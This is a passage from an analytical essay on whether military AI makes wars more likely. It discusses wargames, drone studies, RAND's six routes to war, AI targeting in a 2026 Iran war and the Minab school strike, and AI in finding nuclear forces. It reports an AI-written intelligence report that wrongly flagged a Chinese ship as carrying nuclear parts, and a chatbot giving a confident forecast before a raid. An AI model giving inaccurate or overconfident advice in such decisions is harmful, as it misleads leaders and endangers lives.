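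In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, proposes keeping AI out of launch decisions but using it to predict how an adversary would react to American moves. He imagines a model estimating how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model would give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys the base on Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2 per cent chance that it strikes Hawaii with one. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they can predict reactions better than people can.

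The table applies Lin's conditions to that proposal and to two of Lin's own examples.

| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Planning missile routes before a war | Predicting an enemy's reactions in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Civilian firms do similar work | Yes | Partly | Only loosely |
| People have time to check | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Facts can show whether the output was right | Yes | Mostly | No |
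| The forces can work without it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stays one input of several |
| Something can limit the damage of a failure | Yes | Yes, before launch | Only if someone doubts the answer |

Peters's proposal does worst on the fourth condition. No one has ever bombed Hainan, so there is no record of China's response to show whether a forecast of 10 per cent should have been 1 per cent or 40. Lin says AI is poorly suited to judging intent.

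An AI model that accurately predicted a rival's threshold for using nuclear weapons would restrain leaders who would otherwise cross it by mistake, but it would embolden those who had stayed well short of it because they were unsure where it was. An American president who saw a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation might well call off a strike on Hainan. But a leader planning to seize a disputed island could use the same kind of model to find out how much he could take before his rival used nuclear weapons.

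Lin's conditions measure the danger of a system failing, so they miss the danger of one that works. Route planning does fairly well on them, yet it makes a first strike more likely to succeed. Lin knows that a working system can be dangerous, and his first example is an adversary that uses AI to locate submarines. He also insists that the risk depends on the military forces around the software, since a wrong alert is most dangerous to a state that plans to launch on warning.

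Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The United States continuously vets everyone with access to its nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debts, drug use or security violations, and Lin suggests AI could flag cases for people to review. This would reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch but have little effect on whether a government chose to attack.

Lin has since sounded more worried. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Lin's conditions offer little protection against these dangers, since much of that information would come from systems outside the nuclear forces.

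### A game in which the rival's AI was a mystery

The best-known experiment supporting the view that AI steadies rivals is *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In early 2023 they recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security. Each played an adviser to Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. They split the players at random into two groups, whose briefings differed only in their information about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other learned that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

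The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, each more severe than the last. After an initial crisis, Purple fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. It then launched conventional strikes across the region that hit Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

The two groups mostly behaved alike. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how hard they pushed Purple in the first round, which parts of its military network they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Most players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves. The significant difference came in the last round, when the players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a stronger conventional response, hoping that a hard blow would end the fighting. The others preferred limited strikes. There were signs of this in the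 first round. Players who knew what Purple's AI could do chose the mildest signals ten times, against four in the other group, and mid-level pressure in 36 per cent of their moves, against 60 per cent.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to be stabilising as destabilising, and that it "does not pose risks on its own". The game's design cannot support such a broad claim. The rival, Purple, had AI in both versions, so the game compared a known AI capability with an unknown one, and no group faced a rival without AI. The sample was also too small to reliably detect any but very large effects. With 14 or 15 people on each side, a standard calculation suggests that the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about one standard deviation, which is very large for human behaviour. Jensen and his colleagues acknowledge the small sample and recommend adding a group with no AI and more players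 from outside the United States.

The result that did reach statistical significance supports the narrower claim that rivals behave more cautiously when they know what the other side's AI does. This is an argument for openness about military AI, but it gives no reason to expect a state to become more cautious simply because it or its rival adopts the technology.

### Whether better prediction prevents war

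If governments sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win, better forecasts should bring their estimates closer together and leave more room for a deal. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a Stanford summer research project, considers this argument and cites a statistical study by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, who found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into military disputes with many casualties. The satellites reveal an enemy's strength and make surprise attacks harder. The finding is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about AI, and states that own satellites also differ from others in wealth, armaments and alliances, any of which might explain part of the result.

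The essay itself is doubtful, because a state that looks weak gets worse terms from its rival and so has a reason to make itself hard to predict. In a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states that begin with no military secrets may choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably or hiding parts of their budgets. The essay expects prediction to reduce wars between a great power and a much weaker state, but to have less effect between two great powers that can both make forecasts and hide information.

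Events in 2026 fit the worry about hiding. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that Chinese companies used AI to find American troops and equipment and published the results, and that the United States responded by asking for a halt to the distribution of satellite images. One company, MizarVision, says it identified weapons deployments in the Middle East before the conflict escalated, and that it tracked the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president "months in advance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Another, Jing'an, claims to have followed more than 100 American warships. The firms have a commercial interest in these claims, and the Daily Herald reported that American officials and former intelligence analysts doubt some of them. If the claims are even roughly true, the military build-up was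 visible in both cases but did not produce a settlement.

One reason may be that pictures of ships reveal much more about what a state could do than about what it would accept. Accurate prediction also doesn't reassure a state that fears a rival's future strength. In the example of the AI breakthrough, B attacked because it had correctly judged the shift in power, and it might have stayed at peace if its forecast had been worse.

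AI also makes deception easier. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", helping states hide their nuclear forces and so preserve deterrence. But deception can also make a crisis worse. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, says AI makes intelligence work faster but fears that fakes made with simple AI tools are destroying leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

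AI can mislead even when no enemy fakes anything. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst in Bradley's own command who used a large language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The title may overstate how close the two countries came to war, since states have boarded ships without fighting over it. The case is still a direct counterexample to the idea that AI will reliably verify information, but it is only one case, and nobody has published how often AI has caught a human analyst's mistake.

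### How a defender's lead looks to its rival

The view that AI steadies rivals is most persuasive when the defender has the better AI. If a state content with the status quo can see an attack coming and defeat it easily, its rivals have less to gain from attacking. According to the essay on prediction, AI forecasting is likely to favour defenders for the next 5 to 15 years.

A rival may see defensive AI as a threat, since software that warns a defender of approaching ships can also guide missiles to them. Washington may regard its AI as protection for Taiwan, while Beijing, which claims the island, sees the same systems as a way to perpetuate an injustice. The American lead in AI unnerved Chinese officials in the summer of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Evan Medeiros, a former official on the US National Security Council, told the newspaper that they see a gap that may favour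 the United States and seem more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons or missile defence. This is one American's account of Chinese thinking, but it suggests that a frightened rival may try to negotiate rather than attack.

China is also building its own systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals, published by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, that sought AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The requests do not show whether China was reacting to the United States or would have wanted these tools anyway.

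In the CSIS game, players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region to see what Purple was doing. Some worried that Purple, or its software, would take this for preparation to attack and send forces of its own, but the players decided the information was worth the risk. Purple followed a script, so the game could not show how a real rival would react. This limits CSIS's finding that the game produced no security dilemma, the situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and arm in turn.

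Even if AI made nuclear war less likely, it might not reduce aggression. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* returns to a 1960s argument by the strategist Glenn Snyder. On the usual reading, two states that can destroy each other avoid nuclear war but still fight at lower levels, because each trusts the other not to go further. If AI made retaliation more certain and accidents less likely, a government might feel safer seizing a few islands. The article uses fictional scenarios, which can show how this might happen but not how often it would.

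Several findings would count against the view that AI steadies rivals. Records from real crises might show that leaders with AI-assisted warning decided faster and consulted less. Rivals might raise the alert levels of their nuclear forces in response to a defender's new systems. In a larger version of the CSIS game, with a control group and an opponent free to react, players with AI might escalate more than those without it.

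### Six routes to war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND set out the sceptical case in a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, considers these routes.

1. Shifts in the balance of power: AI gives a state a significant military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
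2. Preventive war: leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage and consider attacking to stop it.
3. Lower costs of aggression: AI greatly reduces the human and material cost of war, so the barriers to attacking look lower.
4. Upheaval at home: AI causes economic and social turmoil, and leaders turn public anger against a foreign enemy.
5. Accidents: AI systems take military actions that nobody intended and start or worsen a crisis.
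6. Distorted decisions: AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice, which leads to miscalculation and escalation.

Each route depends on a condition that AI may not meet. In the first three, the advantage or the saving has to be significant. In the fourth, the turmoil has to be severe enough for leaders to want a distraction. In the last two, the machines have to make serious mistakes that people fail to correct. Burdette and his colleagues argue that even if AI meets the condition, the forces that have restrained war in the past remain in place. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements catch some errors. Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of the six routes is likely to trigger a major war directly.

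Several conditions must all hold before AI leads to war, which supports this conclusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on the first route there is a 30 per cent chance that AI gives some state a large advantage, a 50 per cent chance that its leaders believe in it, a 20 per cent chance that they then prefer force to a deal, and a 10 per cent chance that they disregard the risk of nuclear retaliation. The chance of war by this route is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.3 per cent. The conclusion might fail if there are several such routes, since six independent ones with the same odds would give a combined chance of about 1.8 per cent.

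The calculation treats the chances of the last two steps as fixed, but leaders who believe in their AI may be readier to use force and less afraid of the response. If those chances rise to 50 and 40 per cent, the result for the first route alone is 3 per cent, ten times higher. Some of the six routes would also weaken the restraints that the sceptics rely on. Leaders cannot manage a crisis well if their software has given them false information, and human oversight is a poor safeguard if the overseers trust the machine too much.

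The sceptical case therefore depends largely on whether deterrence and caution would still hold if AI changed what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash judge a preventive attack over advanced AI unlikely, but they think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. Their view is more reassuring about the state that is behind in an AI race than about the leader.

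Other sceptics doubt that AI will transform war enough to create the advantage. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that people have expected an AI revolution for nearly a century. It argues that commercial AI succeeds because it has favourable institutions around it, and that war lacks these because it is uncertain and the enemy tries to spoil every plan. This is still a good reason to expect disappointments, but it was more convincing in 2023, before American forces used AI in the war against Iran.

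*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, takes a position between the sceptics and their critics. It accepts that machines will not make launch decisions, but predicts that they will change how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining. If that is right, political aims would still decide who goes to war, but AI would have some influence on which aims looked achievable.

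The RAND conclusion is also limited to major wars that AI triggers directly, so it does not rule out an increase in threats, small land grabs or attacks on weak states.

The sceptical view is hard to disprove because politics plays some part in every war. The strongest evidence against it would be internal records showing that a government rejected an attack, then approved it because AI changed its estimate of the likely losses or the chance of success. Evidence that states that adopted military AI went on to start more disputes than similar states that did not would also count against it. The use of AI in a war is much weaker evidence. In Iran, it helps to explain how quickly American forces found their targets, but not why Washington decided to attack.

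## Whether easier use of force leads to more wars

If one side stands to lose less by fighting, Fearon's model predicts more threats and less room for misjudgement. Armed drones are the closest precedent for testing this, because a government can use them to bomb or spy without risking a pilot, and researchers have had about two decades to study how voters, officers and governments react.

### Voters and drones

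In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed, such as whether the government would attack with drones or with soldiers. Because the groups are chosen at random, if many more people approve of the drone attack, the drones are probably the reason. Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of these experiments on Americans in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and concluded that drones had "important but nuanced" effects on support for force. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews this and related research and reports that American presidents, security officials and the public are all more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

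These experiments can show that drones raise approval, but they are much weaker evidence of why. A respondent who reads that the president chose drones may conclude that the mission is too dangerous for soldiers, or too minor to need them, and may be reacting to that guess. One remedy is to tell respondents that the weather dictated the choice. Respondents also face no consequences for approving of an attack, and a government can attack without their approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, points out that earlier studies of autonomous weapons relied almost entirely on Americans and often made the target a terrorist, which may have inflated approval. People who would let a drone kill a terrorist might still oppose invading a neighbouring country.

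The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked 259 Americans whether they approved of three acts that such surveys often blur together: sending aircraft into a hostile area, shooting down the other side's aircraft, and escalating after losing their own. The answers differed clearly depending on whether the aircraft had a crew. The question about escalation bears most on whether a clash turns into a war. The respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they do not represent the country.

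### Losing a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, wanted to know whether Russia responded differently because the drone had no crew.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played an American planning cell in a crisis between two invented countries, the US ally Dakastan and its neighbour Katunia. Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12, lost with all four people on board, for the other three. The scenario was otherwise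 the same.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, moving flights back from the border or escorting them with fighters, though one threatened force if there was another incident. Six of the seven teams worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation, so that fear did not distinguish the two groups. Only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces.

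Lin-Greenberg does not attempt statistical inference from seven games, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance of randomly assigning the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. A survey experiment on military officers also supported the result. The game has more serious limits. Its players were officers, while politicians usually make such decisions, and nobody played Katunia. The American aircraft was also already flying near a hostile border when the story began, so the game tests how a government responds to a loss, not whether it would have sent the aircraft at all.

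Lin-Greenberg examines that earlier decision in *The Remote Revolution*, a book that draws on wargames, surveys, archives and case studies. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that states are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force", though so far the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. He calls this greater willingness a moral hazard, meaning that leaders take more risks because they expect to lose less. Russia's behaviour in 2025 fits this pattern. It frequently flew drones into NATO territory, where NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down, but nobody tried to shoot down three Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace that September.

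Using drones can raise the risk of war by making clashes more frequent and lower it by making responses milder. Suppose a rival shoots down one flight in ten, and a government retaliates with strikes after 60 per cent of the losses that kill a crew but only 5 per cent of drone losses. Ten crewed flights a year then lead to an average of 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 retaliatory strikes, and ten drone flights to 0.05. The government would have to fly twelve times as many drones to reach the same risk as with crewed flights. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but drones make crises safer overall only if the number of flights grows by a smaller factor than the chance of retaliation falls.

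The calculation covers only how the government that loses the aircraft responds. A drone that bombs a barracks kills people just as a piloted aircraft would, and the victims' government has the same reasons to hit back. Lin-Greenberg's wargame did not test that case, because its drone was unarmed. The calculation also leaves out coercion. Amy Zegart of Stanford surveyed experienced foreign officers studying at American war colleges, and their answers suggested that armed drones make threats more credible, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*.

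### Comparing states

Another approach is to compare the records of states with and without armed drones, but the two groups differed before any of them obtained drones. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Security threats such as terrorism were one reason they did so. The type of government made no significant difference up to 2010, but after that non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain them.

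If 10 of 20 states with drones later had a border clash, compared with 5 of 20 states without them, drones might have doubled the risk, or most of the buyers might already have had hostile neighbours. A better study would compare each buyer with an equally threatened state that did not buy drones, and with its own record before the purchase. It would also count shootdowns separately from wars, since a database of military incidents could include a hundred lost drones without anyone having started a war.

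The effect may also differ inside states. An article in Lawfare argues that drones could make civil wars more common, longer and deadlier, partly because they make quick government victories less likely. Cheap weapons also give weak groups the means to start fights.

### Robots and the Russian public

The most direct study of autonomous weapons is *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation from August 2023 that RAND published in July 2026. It uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, robots can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of war, and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would give America's competitors a marginal extra incentive to use force against the third country.

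Based on the model, the author advises the United States, as a defender, to use technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, and to put less weight on making the fighting cheaper. This makes sense if the attacker mainly doubts that the United States will intervene at all, because a country that can mobilise cheaply is more likely to intervene.

The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, so the author also tested one link by surveying the Russian public. In a scenario of military intervention, the use of robotic technology had no significant effect on support, while moral arguments had the largest effect. This finding weakens the case for the third mechanism in Russia, if the political benefits of fighting depend on public approval. Robots may still affect support, because a survey can miss a small effect and Russians may be guarded when strangers ask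 about war. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that results from American surveys apply elsewhere, especially in states where leaders need little public consent to attack.

### What AI did in the war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Those strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

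*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It helped commanders identify targets, find the unit best placed to hit each one, and choose munitions and a direction of attack. Anthropic's language model Claude had been part of the system since late 2024, and commanders could use the two together to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the software could review the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Maven had already cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes before the war, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

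The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the opening day was roughly three times as intense as the average. Singer notes in AI Frontiers that Iran also used AI to track and target tankers and American helicopters.

Maven saved planners' time, whereas drones keep the attacker's personnel out of danger. In the terms of the RAND model, Maven mainly affected the attacker's prospects of success, and the attackers still took casualties. On 1 March an undetected Iranian drone killed six American reservists at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that Army investigators called the Iranian bombardment of US bases in those first hours the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces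 and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor writes that President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections on 3 November.

Iran comes close to the case O'Hanlon worried about, in which a leader hopes to win by removing the enemy's leadership in a single attack. The attack removed Khamenei, but his son took over and the war went on.

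### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry said about 120 children were killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, but within two weeks the military had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

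The mistake began long before the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military in 2026.

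Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error.

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime", as Klare reports.
- Officials involved in the inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to spot outdated intelligence. They also said that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and that no member of those teams had reviewed the site.
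- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain warnings to check old intelligence again, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
- Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

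The second and third accounts are hard to reconcile, since in one the staff wrongly expected the software to warn them and in the other a warning was available. Both may be true of different people or different programs. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. A slower process using the same database would also have started with a school marked as a military site, but it would have given someone more time to look at a photograph.

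Associated Press (2026) reported that by July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had not formally released its findings. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg learned in October that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the midterms. The report was still unpublished in late November. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the White House rejected.

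Minab is evidence about how the United States fought, but it also bears on the decision to go to war. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If Maven made 1,000 targets in a day look feasible, AI may have affected the size of the attack Trump approved, even if he would have attacked anyway.

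### The decision to attack

There is little evidence that AI helped persuade Washington to go to war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory and that wars like this one have surprised them. This is a plausible reading of the result, but he was not present when the decision was made, and American leaders also expected a quick victory from heavy bombing in Iraq in 2003, without anything like Maven. Singer wrote in June that nobody had linked either the decision to go to war or the use of AI in the war to the usual fears about AI.

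The Russian outlet Nakanune.ru's *ИИ ошибся в войне с Ираном?* ("Did AI get the war with Iran wrong?") cites The Wall Street Journal for the claim that Claude was used to plan both the opening strikes on Iran and the January 2026 operation in which American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The article adds its own supposition that Trump, impressed by the success in Caracas, trusted AI to defeat Iran very quickly. An easy success may well have encouraged him, as Crimea may have encouraged Putin, but it could have done so whatever software the planners used.

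In December 2025 Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Elon Musk putting questions to Musk's chatbot Grok, according to *Time magazine exposes recklessness at the heart of Trump’s warmongering*, an account of a Time article published by the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper hostile to Washington. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces seized Maduro, and Grok predicted widespread celebration. The Tehran Times says this answer prompted the raid of 3 January. The reported conversation does not establish that, and the timing counts against it, because the American build-up was already visible months earlier, according to MizarVision. Still, a president who is close to a decision may be looking for one more reason, and a confident forecast from a chatbot could supply it. That influence would come from the chatbot's advice and would have little to do with force being easier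 to use.

The order of events in Ukraine and Gaza makes it less likely that AI affected the decision to go to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before either side had developed its current AI-guided drones, and Ukraine, the defender, has done much of that development. Ukrainian manufacturers are also cautious about the technology. One developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven has changed since then.

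Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023, and the attack was sufficient reason without AI targeting software. The Gospel and Lavender systems, which Schneider says Israel reportedly used there, may have affected how many places it bombed and how long it kept finding new targets. A constant supply of targets could make a war harder to stop, but neither effect concerns whether a war starts.

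### Strong states and missing records

Powerful states attack weaker ones for many reasons and can also afford the best software, so a list of recent wars would link AI with aggression even if AI had no influence. The United States was far stronger than Iran and Venezuela, and Israel far stronger than Hamas, before any of them used AI. Ukraine is the main exception, and AI came into wide use there after the invasion. The list also leaves out every case in which a leader considered an AI-assisted plan and rejected it.

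Even a decade of data may not show whether AI leads to more wars. If 20 states adopted advanced military AI, and each would normally start a war once in a hundred years, they would be expected to start two wars in ten years. If AI doubled the rate, they would start about four, but even if AI had no effect, four or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. A study that counted threats, blockades and small seizures of territory would have more cases to work with.

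Documents would be more useful, but governments seldom release them. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that states have not been transparent even about their use of armed drones, a much older technology. For Iran, the most informative documents would be the estimates of American casualties and the war's length that Trump saw before 28 February, with a record of which ones relied on AI. Earlier versions of the war plan would show whether the opening attack grew once Maven could handle more targets. If Trump or his advisers also questioned chatbots about Iran, the logs would show what they asked and whether they asked it before or after the decision to attack. Historians would need the same kinds of documents for attacks that a president considered and rejected.

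## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

The United States could attack Iran and Venezuela without fearing nuclear retaliation. A government considering an attack on a nuclear-armed rival has to fear retaliation as long as some of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike. This restrains even states that are much richer than their opponents. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic weight but little power to make it do what it strongly opposes. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in the same interview that an attacker could remove this restraint by destroying the whole arsenal, cutting the links that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down whatever the victim launched.

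A state that fears losing its weapons this way has a reason to fire first, but usually a weak one. Suppose A would lose 100 if B struck first, 80 if A fired first and destroyed some of B's weapons, and nothing if neither fired. Firing first is then better for A only if A believes the chance that B will attack is above 80 per cent. No government would believe that in ordinary times, but a false warning during a crisis could convince a government of it within minutes.

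B may also become bolder without planning a nuclear strike. Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons than on who is willing to take the greater risk, so B could press its demands harder if both sides believed A's missiles were vulnerable.

### Accuracy, sensors and money

The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy, *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), predates the current generation of AI. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons. States protect these weapons by putting them in reinforced silos (hardening), hiding them and having many of them. Better accuracy has made hardening less effective. According to the policy brief on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo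 in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the expected number of surviving silos falls from 166 at the 1985 rate to 2 at the 2017 rate.

AI had little to do with that change, which came from better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation. But the change leaves hidden forces as the main guarantee of retaliation, which makes finding them more valuable. Lieber and Press think finding them is also becoming easier. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process their data. Lieber and Press advise Washington to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Ryan Snyder and Benoît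 Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the article gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were in danger.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. If it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the side with better AI can afford to build more interceptors than its rival has missiles, along with fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones.

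Pimpale's own figures support a saving smaller than tenfold. In the accounts he uses from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up about half of one company's costs and 70 per cent of the other's. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects production costs to fall somewhat, since parts such as the devices that measure which way a satellite is facing cost far more to design and test than to make.

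### Launchers on the road

China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and that photographs of the truck launchers, some from parades in Beijing, could train software to recognise them. Horowitz says that drones could watch the launchers for long periods, and that algorithms might combine several kinds of data quickly enough to follow them almost in real time.

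Processing speed matters because the launchers are on trucks that can move. A launcher that can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after it was last sighted, but only 13 square kilometres after two minutes. In most published models the attacker bombards the whole area in which the launcher might be, so faster processing lets it attack more launchers with a limited number of warheads. But faster processing does not shorten the missile's flight, and the launcher can keep moving during the nearly half an hour that a missile from another continent takes to arrive.

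For his 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Hide and Seek*, the nuclear policy researcher Thomas MacDonald simulated fleets of radar satellites. He found that tracking mobile launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that are cheap or already available would defeat the system. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he criticised other scholars for assuming that the launchers' crews would operate them badly. If Pimpale is right about costs, the satellites might cost tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could easily afford, but the same countermeasures would still work.

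Mobile launchers can be vulnerable even when they are hard to track, because an attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor information by bombing a larger area. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but concluded that the size of the American arsenal meant the missiles' survival was not guaranteed.

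### Submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it, and shipping is making the background noisier. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater, according to Winter-Levy.

AI might help detect submarines by picking out faint sounds from the noise and by combining sonar with other evidence, such as small disturbances in the magnetic field or traces of a wake in satellite radar images. Horowitz suggests that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could give early warning of passing submarines. An Australian study announced in 3Ai's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) warned that hiding missile submarines from such systems might become impossible.

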